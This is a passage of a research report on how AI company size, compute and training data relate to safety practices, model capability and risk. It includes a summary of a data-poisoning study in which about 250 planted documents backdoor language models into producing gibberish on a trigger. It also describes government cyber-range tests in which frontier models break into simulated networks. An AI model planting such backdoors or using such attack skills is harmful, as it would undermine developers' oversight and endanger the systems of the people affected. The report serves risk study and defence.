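Three of the four correlations are positive and one is slightly negative, and none is statistically significant. The scorecards seem to largely agree about the companies they share, but they cover different sets of companies. Eight companies appear on both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index, and their rankings on the two have a correlation of 0.79. For the Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute picked developers with highly capable models, plus at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.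 For the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues also included IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places although they were worth far less than Google or Amazon. Among the seven companies on both lists that have a market price, the correlation between valuation and transparency is 0.65.

Size therefore looks like a fair predictor of safety practices among developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but a poor one across a wider range of AI companies. Even among the top developers, the link may not mean that size makes companies careful. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best scores at the end of 2024, when Anthropic was worth about $18 billion, and they still led the AI Safety Index in July 2026, when Anthropic was worth many times as much. Because their valuations changed while their safety rankings hardly did, they lowered the correlation in 2024 and raised it in 2026.

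### The Frontier Model Forum

The best evidence that large companies have better practices comes from the scores of Frontier Model Forum members in the White House study. The Forum is an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, and its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. By the valuations above, the median member was worth about $1.9 trillion and the median non-member about $180 billion.

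Forum membership may explain the scores better than size does. Anthropic, a member, scored 80%, while Apple and Nvidia, the two most valuable companies on the list, weren't members and scored 13% and 50%. The forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues gave a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and mostly forum members received it. But that point adds only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap. A more likely reason for most of the gap is that forum members build the models the promises were written for. A company that mainly builds software on top of other developers' models has less reason to set up a programme for testing dangerous abilities.

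The forum's members do much less well on transparency. Wan and colleagues scored five of them, which averaged 38 out of 100, slightly below the 42 of the other eight companies, and all ranked between fourth and ninth. The five disclosed less than the others about how they build their models and slightly more about how people may use them. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, being large may keep a company from adopting the worst practices but give it no reason to adopt the best ones.

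Wan and colleagues also compared established technology firms with start-ups. The established firms did better on average, scoring 46 against 36, but without IBM's 95 their average falls below that of the start-ups.

### Customers, effort and priorities

Several characteristics, including the type of customer, separate companies on the Transparency Index better than size does. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30 and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask what went into the model and how the developer tested it, whereas few people ask that before using a chatbot. IBM advertises its models to businesses partly as trustworthy.

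Business customers don't seem to have the same effect on other practices. In the White House study, IBM, Salesforce and Cohere, which sold mainly to businesses, scored between 43% and 53%, well below OpenAI and Google, which have huge numbers of consumers. Companies may disclose what business customers ask about, which needn't include tests for severe risks to the public. The high average transparency score for business sellers also depends on three companies, since Amazon scored only 39.

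A company's transparency score also depends on the effort it puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues asked companies to fill in their own transparency reports. Seven did, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because a company can disclose facts that no outsider could have found. Companies could also send corrections and further information after seeing their first scores, which raised the average score by almost 10 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

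But the companies that took part also seem to have been more open already. They averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that depend on public information, such as a log of changes to the model, while the others averaged 3.5.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency, since companies in similar circumstances behave so differently. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, IBM earned every point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. This explanation is close to circular, because the main evidence that a company prioritizes transparency is that it discloses a lot. But the differences between companies do rule out the idea that they are simply unable to be more open. Writer, which investors valued at roughly $2 billion, published the computing power and energy it used in training,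 while Google and OpenAI did not.

AI company leaders' statements about safety are an unreliable guide to their priorities. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Mistral, whose leaders regularly play down severe risks, did come last on the institute's AI Safety Index, as their statements would suggest.

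### What happens as companies grow

Following the same companies over time is better for studying the effects of growth, which a comparison of different companies at one moment can't show. It also controls for fixed differences between companies, such as their country or their founders' views.

Four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all pledged in some form to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but now says it would consider a pause depending on their actions. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky model without similar protections.

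Anthropic and OpenAI became far more valuable while this was happening, but their growth may not have caused it. Google and Meta were already among the world's largest companies when they made their pledges. The companies' own conditions suggest that competition is the cause. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team of any size takes less care when it has a close rival.

Large developers still have more safety rules than smaller ones. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, while Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Every company with a framework was worth at least $200 billion. Of the four without one, only Alibaba was worth that much. New laws in the United States and Europe may partly explain this, since the institute notes that companies updated their frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

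Companies can also move two or three places in the ranking within a few months. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they criticised the company over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it. Meta published a fuller safety framework and ran more tests for dangerous abilities. Its valuation was above $1 trillion throughout, so size can't explain its improvement.

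Transparency scores go back further. Wan and colleagues' index has covered six companies since 2023.

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

OpenAI became less transparent over these two years while Anthropic became more transparent, though both companies grew enormously. The largest drops in transparency scores came between 2024 and 2025, when Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Over the same period, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

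The 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for that year, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the index's own team, shows that participation fell overall, with 30% of the companies the team approached agreeing to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

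Some of the decline is real, however, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral released the weights of its earlier main model but not those of its new one. Small companies did this too. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. Wan and colleagues connect these changes to AI's transition from a research field to a commercial market. If they are right, commercial pressure on the whole industry would matter more than any one company's growth.

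### Publishing a practice and following it

All three scorecards rely mainly on what companies publish, which probably favours large ones. Writing a whistleblowing policy, a safety framework and a long report on each model takes lawyers, policy staff and researchers, and a company with 100 employees may have none to spare. It might test its models carefully but never write up the results. Wan and colleagues think the Frontier Model Forum's members use their greater resources to write such policies, which would explain why they score slightly higher on the indicators about use. If so, the true relation between size and safety practices is weaker than the scores suggest.

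The bias can also work against a large company. Apple is secretive about unreleased products, so its 13% may understate what it does in private. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. Companies may also withhold details of their security because attackers could use them. On protecting trained models from theft, the companies earned only about 23% of the available points on average, and Apple, Nvidia and Meta earned none. A low score could therefore reflect either poor security or discretion. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

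Published policies can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute's experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The institute says it can't check most of the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Tests of models' behaviour can reveal some of what the documents leave out, and the institute uses a few in one of the six areas it assesses.

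Safety grades also depend on the grader's priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share that concern. One of the six graded areas covers the danger that people lose control of very advanced AI, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Someone more worried about fraud or privacy would weigh the evidence differently. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly right, since a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Meta scored higher despite its history of open-weight models.

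### Large companies that use AI

Most large companies use AI without building frontier models, and studies of them also suggest that size doesn't guarantee good practice. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined what 2,972 companies around the world disclose about AI. The sample consists largely of big firms because the researchers chose companies partly for their high market value and large workforce. About 44% publicly said they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight by the board or one of its committees. But only 13% said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. 72% reported no assessment of AI's impact on people or the environment.

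These figures don't include a comparable group of small firms, so they can't show whether large firms do better. In the report's foreword, UNESCO's Lidia Brito says that multinationals can afford ethics teams and compliance systems that smaller firms struggle to pay for. That is plausible, but many companies in the sample hadn't disclosed a policy on human oversight, which they could presumably afford.

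Research on responsible AI, which covers topics such as fairness, privacy and safety, is also rare in industry. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a study of publications from 2010 to 2022 found that about 90% of companies with at least one US AI patent had published no responsible AI research. The sample includes many small firms that publish little research of any kind, so the figure shows how rare such work is more than how company size affects it.

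Surveys can easily exaggerate the effect of size. Most of the companies that answered one survey on responsible AI had at least 1,000 employees, and Ohio State Moritz College of Law's *Large Companies provided most of the responses* suggests this could be because larger companies do more on responsible AI and so were more eager to reply. Larger companies may also just have had someone whose job was to answer.

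*Doing versus saying* (Bughin, 2025) found that only a small minority of large global firms had put responsible AI into practice on a wide scale. Pressure from society was linked more to announcing rules for AI, while pressure from competitors was linked more to applying them. It also found that firms with better data, technical systems and AI staff did more at every stage, from designing rules to applying them widely.

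The finding on competition seems to contradict the experience of frontier developers, who cite their rivals as a reason to weaken their promises, because the two kinds of company face different pressures. A bank or retailer that uses AI may lose customers if its system makes embarrassing mistakes, so competition gives it a reason to be careful. A frontier developer may lose more customers by releasing a model three months late than from such mistakes.

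## Do money, compute and data volume predict what a company's models can do?

Size predicts what a company's models can do better than it predicts how carefully the company works. Training compute is expensive, and models trained with more of it generally score higher on tests. Some harms are possible only with a very capable model, so this link between money and capability is the best reason to expect size and risk to be related.

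### What more compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the link using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their position to compute or to a "secret sauce" of techniques that their rivals lack. Their measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. They fitted this equation:

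$$\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is a model's score as a fraction and *c* is its training compute. The other terms stand for the period of release (*δ*), the developer (*ν*) and anything specific to that model (*ε*). The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, used because scores can't exceed 100%, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top.

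The estimate for *β<sub>c</sub>* is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.2, which would lift a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% to only 95%. The estimated gain was smaller among the larger models from major developers, where ten times the compute would lift a score of 50% to about 61%.

Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. Mertens and colleagues divided the improvement among four sources:

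| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Techniques shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, more so than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. By a related calculation, compute explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end, which the study summarises as 80–90%. A developer without a huge computing budget is therefore unlikely to have the best model.

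The frontier result depends heavily on two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate because OpenAI hasn't published one. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, the best late model was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73% with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. More compute still contributed about twice as much to the improvement as shared techniques did.

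### Why compute explains less across all models

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to the individual model. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share was higher, at 45%.

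The two results are compatible. Compute explains most of the rise in the best score, but much less of the variation across all 809 models, because most of them were never attempts to beat the best score.

Mertens and colleagues measure each developer's skill by how many times as much compute a typical small developer would need to match its performance. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, Microsoft about 60 times and Nvidia about 61 times. If a small developer's model scored 50%, a typical Nvidia model with the same compute would score about 80%. All ten major developers had higher estimated efficiency than the small ones, but the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that they had any advantage.

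Some of Nvidia's advantage may come from how the study counts compute. Nvidia made one of its most efficient models, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The study's figure for Minitron seems to include only the retraining, which leaves out most of the compute used to produce the model.

Models from the same developer also differ greatly. After accounting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. With equal compute, the more efficient model would score 78% and the other 50%. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) may explain these differences. A model's developer and the compute that developer could afford are therefore only a rough guide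 to what the model can do.

Compute varied even more than efficiency did. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so a company with a much larger budget can usually make up for less efficient techniques.

But abilities that once required a large budget soon become cheap. Between the first and last periods of the study, shared techniques improved models as much as multiplying compute by 7.5 would have, though all of that gain came by the middle period. By the end, major developers needed 50 times less compute to reach a modest score of 15%. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. They point out that cheaper models also lower the cost of misuse.

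### Why the number of tokens says little

Researchers usually estimate training compute with the formula

$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six.

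The same compute can pay for very different amounts of text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (trillion trillion FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 |
| 400 billion | 2.6 trillion | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The first model learns from almost six times as much text as the second, but the two cost about the same to train. Ranking them by data volume would make the first look like a far bigger project.

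Parameter counts can also mislead. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion to process each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 trillion trillion FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion training tokens. A compute estimate that used all 235 billion parameters would be more than ten times too high.

Developers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between a larger model and more text. Until 2022, they mostly chose larger models. Then Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several hundred models of different sizes and found that prediction error, *L*, roughly followed this formula:

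$$L = F + \gamma_N N^{-\theta_N} + \gamma_D D^{-\theta_D}$$

The second term shrinks as parameters increase, and the third shrinks as tokens increase. *F* is the error that adding more of either cannot remove. The two exponents were similar, so it was best to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

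To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which used a similar amount of compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the compute in the table above, the rule would give roughly 230 billion parameters and 4.6 trillion tokens.

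Many developers now train on far more text than Chinchilla's rule calls for. The rule gives the best model for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. Smaller models cost less to run, so a company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model on more text. A high token count may therefore reflect the expected number of customers as much as the model's ability.

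The quality of the text matters too. Web pages contain a lot of repetition and junk, so a developer that filters them well may get a better model from fewer tokens. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, such as worked solutions to math problems. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and "teacher models" as possible parts of a developer's secret sauce.

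Reinforcement learning has further weakened the connection between how much text a model is trained on and what it can do. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model marks the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. This can use a lot of compute but needs little new human writing. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training" when explaining how the model improved on GLM-5.2. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, and it includes reinforcement learning. The two models share a base model, so the size of the main training text can't explain why GLM-5.3 is better.

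Models can also use more compute when they answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes its measured capability. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because they had no data on this extra compute. When they included the ten, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute, though training compute was still the largest factor. Leading models now generally reason in this way, so the 80–90% figure may be too high for them.

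### Where valuation and capability differ

Money improves a company's models only if the company spends it well on developing them. Apple was the most valuable company in the White House study, but in January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Most of Apple's value comes from phones and other products that would sell without a frontier model.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a more extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue or product. They were betting on what its founders might build. SSI also published no research in its first two years.

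That bet could still pay off. SSI expects Nvidia's July 2026 investment to let it increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). By late August the company had raised $7 billion and seemed close to unveiling its first model (Globes, 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). A high valuation can therefore come before capability, because it helps a company buy the compute it needs. Sutskever thinks more data, parameters and compute will still bring progress, but not leaps like those of the past decade.

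Among companies that release leading models, the richer ones' models tend to score higher. The table compares six developers' valuation ranks in July 2026 with the highest scores their public models had reached by the end of May on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests.

| Company | Rank by valuation | Best public model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
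| Meta | 2 | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Alibaba | 5 | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | 6 | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

The rank correlation between valuation and model score is 0.6, but with only six companies it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The four most valuable companies had the four best models, but valuation did not predict their order, and OpenAI came first despite being worth the least of the four. Valuation was also a poor guide further down the ranking, where Moonshot, a Chinese start-up worth much less than Alibaba, scored 151.6 with its Kimi K2.6.

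Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include some much larger mismatches:

| Model | Developer | Released | Compute (trillion trillion FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
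| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 using a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored only one point higher, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if that figure were ten times too high, xAI would have used over ten times as much compute as DeepSeek for about the same result. However, DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other developers' progress.

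### How long a lead lasts

A large developer's lead matters less if others can soon match it for a fraction of the cost. The usual measure is how long ago the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, were as good as today's best open-weight ones. Epoch AI put this lag at three months in October 2025 and at an average of four months between January and May 2026. The 2026 gap was about 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

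Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models 4–6 months behind when the questions are public and 8–10 months behind when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models for public tests or accidentally train on the questions. If so, the private benchmarks are the better guide, and Epoch AI's four-month estimate may understate the lag.

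The lag also depends on the skill. For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind, down from 6–10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months in October, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI still considered it significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models. By these comparisons, the leading US developers, which are worth far more than Z.ai, were roughly six months ahead of it in overall ability and four months ahead in cyber ability.

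Large companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba does so regularly. The lag therefore measures how fast an ability becomes available to everyone, which is related to how fast small companies catch up but isn't the same thing.

### Dangerous abilities at the frontier

Tests of cyberattack skills give the clearest evidence that dangerous abilities appear first at well-funded developers. The AI Security Institute runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and requires 32 steps. The institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps.

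OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute thinks such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If that is right, a company that spends heavily on a better programming assistant will also tend to produce a model that is better at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

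The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a deliberate weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, and its designers followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

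| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models came up with theories about how to break in, tested them, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it. No earlier model had worked this way on the institute's ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

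The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

Results from Zero Energy also can't show that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals, because the AI Security Institute hasn't yet published results for other companies' models on that range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other laboratories' models. The case that money matters rests on the results from both ranges and on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were first to complete The Last Ones, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight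 model, released in August, was only about as good at cyberattacks as the closed models of January or February.

Even so, Alphabet's models weren't the first to complete the range, although Alphabet was worth more than either Anthropic or OpenAI in April 2026. A company's valuation also can't explain differences between its own models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its GPT-6 Astra completed it every time.

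### From capability to harm

Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm depends partly on how developers release it. The company that first builds it may keep it behind safeguards or not release it, but an open-weight model may have the same ability several months later. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that these models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. Criminals may therefore mostly use a smaller company's model for an ability that the largest developers built first.

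The months in between give defenders time to prepare, and the same models can help them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. His objection is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which might not be ready even with four months' warning.

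Many harms don't require a frontier model. A fraudster who wants a thousand convincing emails needs fluent writing, which GPT-4 could provide in 2023 and much cheaper models can provide now. A more capable model adds little to that kind of misuse, which depends more on how many people have access and how good the safeguards are. Capability matters most for harms that used to require rare expertise, such as breaking into a well-protected network, because a better model can greatly increase the number of people able to cause them.

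## Does training on more data make a model less safe?

Training on more text could make a model less safe, even though the number of training tokens is a poor predictor of what the model can do. A larger collection of web pages probably contains more hate speech, dangerous technical knowledge, private details and pages that someone has tampered with. To test whether the amount of text is the problem, researchers have to vary either the amount or the kind of text while keeping the other the same. Several studies have done this.

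### Hateful text in larger datasets

The best-known evidence against large datasets concerns LAION, a series of public collections of images and captions taken from the web. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared an early version, which had about 400 million images, with the English part of a later one, which had more than 2 billion. A program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of 12.8 million sampled from the larger.

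Birhane and colleagues describe this as a rise of about 12%. That figure is cautious because it compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one. The measured rate rose by about 15%. The number of hateful captions grew far more, from roughly 1.2 million to 8 million, but mostly because the larger dataset was more than five times the size of the smaller one.

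When LAION built the larger dataset, it also relaxed its rule about how closely an image must match its caption, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that it drew on worse parts of the web. Either change could have raised the share of hateful captions even if the dataset had not grown. The study therefore shows that one organisation's way of collecting more data lowered the data's quality, but not that larger datasets are always worse.

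*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested models of the same design trained on one dataset or the other. The models matched each photograph of a face to one of eight labels, "human being" or seven offensive alternatives. Models trained on the larger dataset assigned "human being" about half as often. They labelled Black women "criminal" twice as often and Black men five times as often.

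The models' behaviour changed much more than the captions did, so the share of hateful captions is probably a poor guide to how biased a model will be. The relaxed matching rule could also have affected this result. These were image-matching models without the safety training that chatbots now receive, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

### Planted documents

Attackers sometimes put harmful text into training data to change how a model behaves, which is known as data poisoning. Researchers had assumed that a large dataset offered some protection because an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous number of documents for a large model.

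*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Its 72 models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for a typical model of the smallest size and 0.00016% for the largest.

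A larger clean dataset therefore made the planted documents neither less nor more effective. But Souly and colleagues argue that a developer who gathers text from more of the web gives an attacker more places to plant documents, while the number the attacker needs stays about the same. This applies only if the extra text comes from sources that outsiders can edit.

It is unclear how serious the threat is for commercial models. Their developers train them on trillions of tokens, far more than these experiments used, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened the effect.

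### The same amount of text with different content

Removing a small part of the training text can greatly change what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of them, they removed documents containing terms related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training text and up to 9% of those in a smaller set used near the end of training. They repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion tokens.

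O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In the harder version of the test, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The filtering stage that used the most compute used less than 1% as much as the training itself.

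The filtered models were also hard to tamper with, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of related text, they still lacked most of the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Safeguards that developers add after the main training failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small and weak by current standards.

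Filtering harmful material out of training data may become more effective as training grows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute. The model trained without those words and phrases scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

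However, larger datasets are harder to filter well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, lists high costs and errors among the difficulties of filtering. A filter that catches 99% of harmful documents misses 10 if there are 1,000 of them, but 1,000 if there are 100,000. If a capable model can learn a dangerous skill from a fixed number of documents, the larger dataset could still contain enough of them after filtering.

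Researchers don't yet know how often that would happen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford found that even a fairly inaccurate filter could work well if they set it to remove more text and trained for long enough, though the stricter setting also removes more harmless material.

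The results for language models may not apply to models trained on genetic or protein sequences, whose developers have also begun to leave dangerous data out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns policymakers that this safeguard may not be robust. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether filtering works better in larger biological models, as it does in language models.

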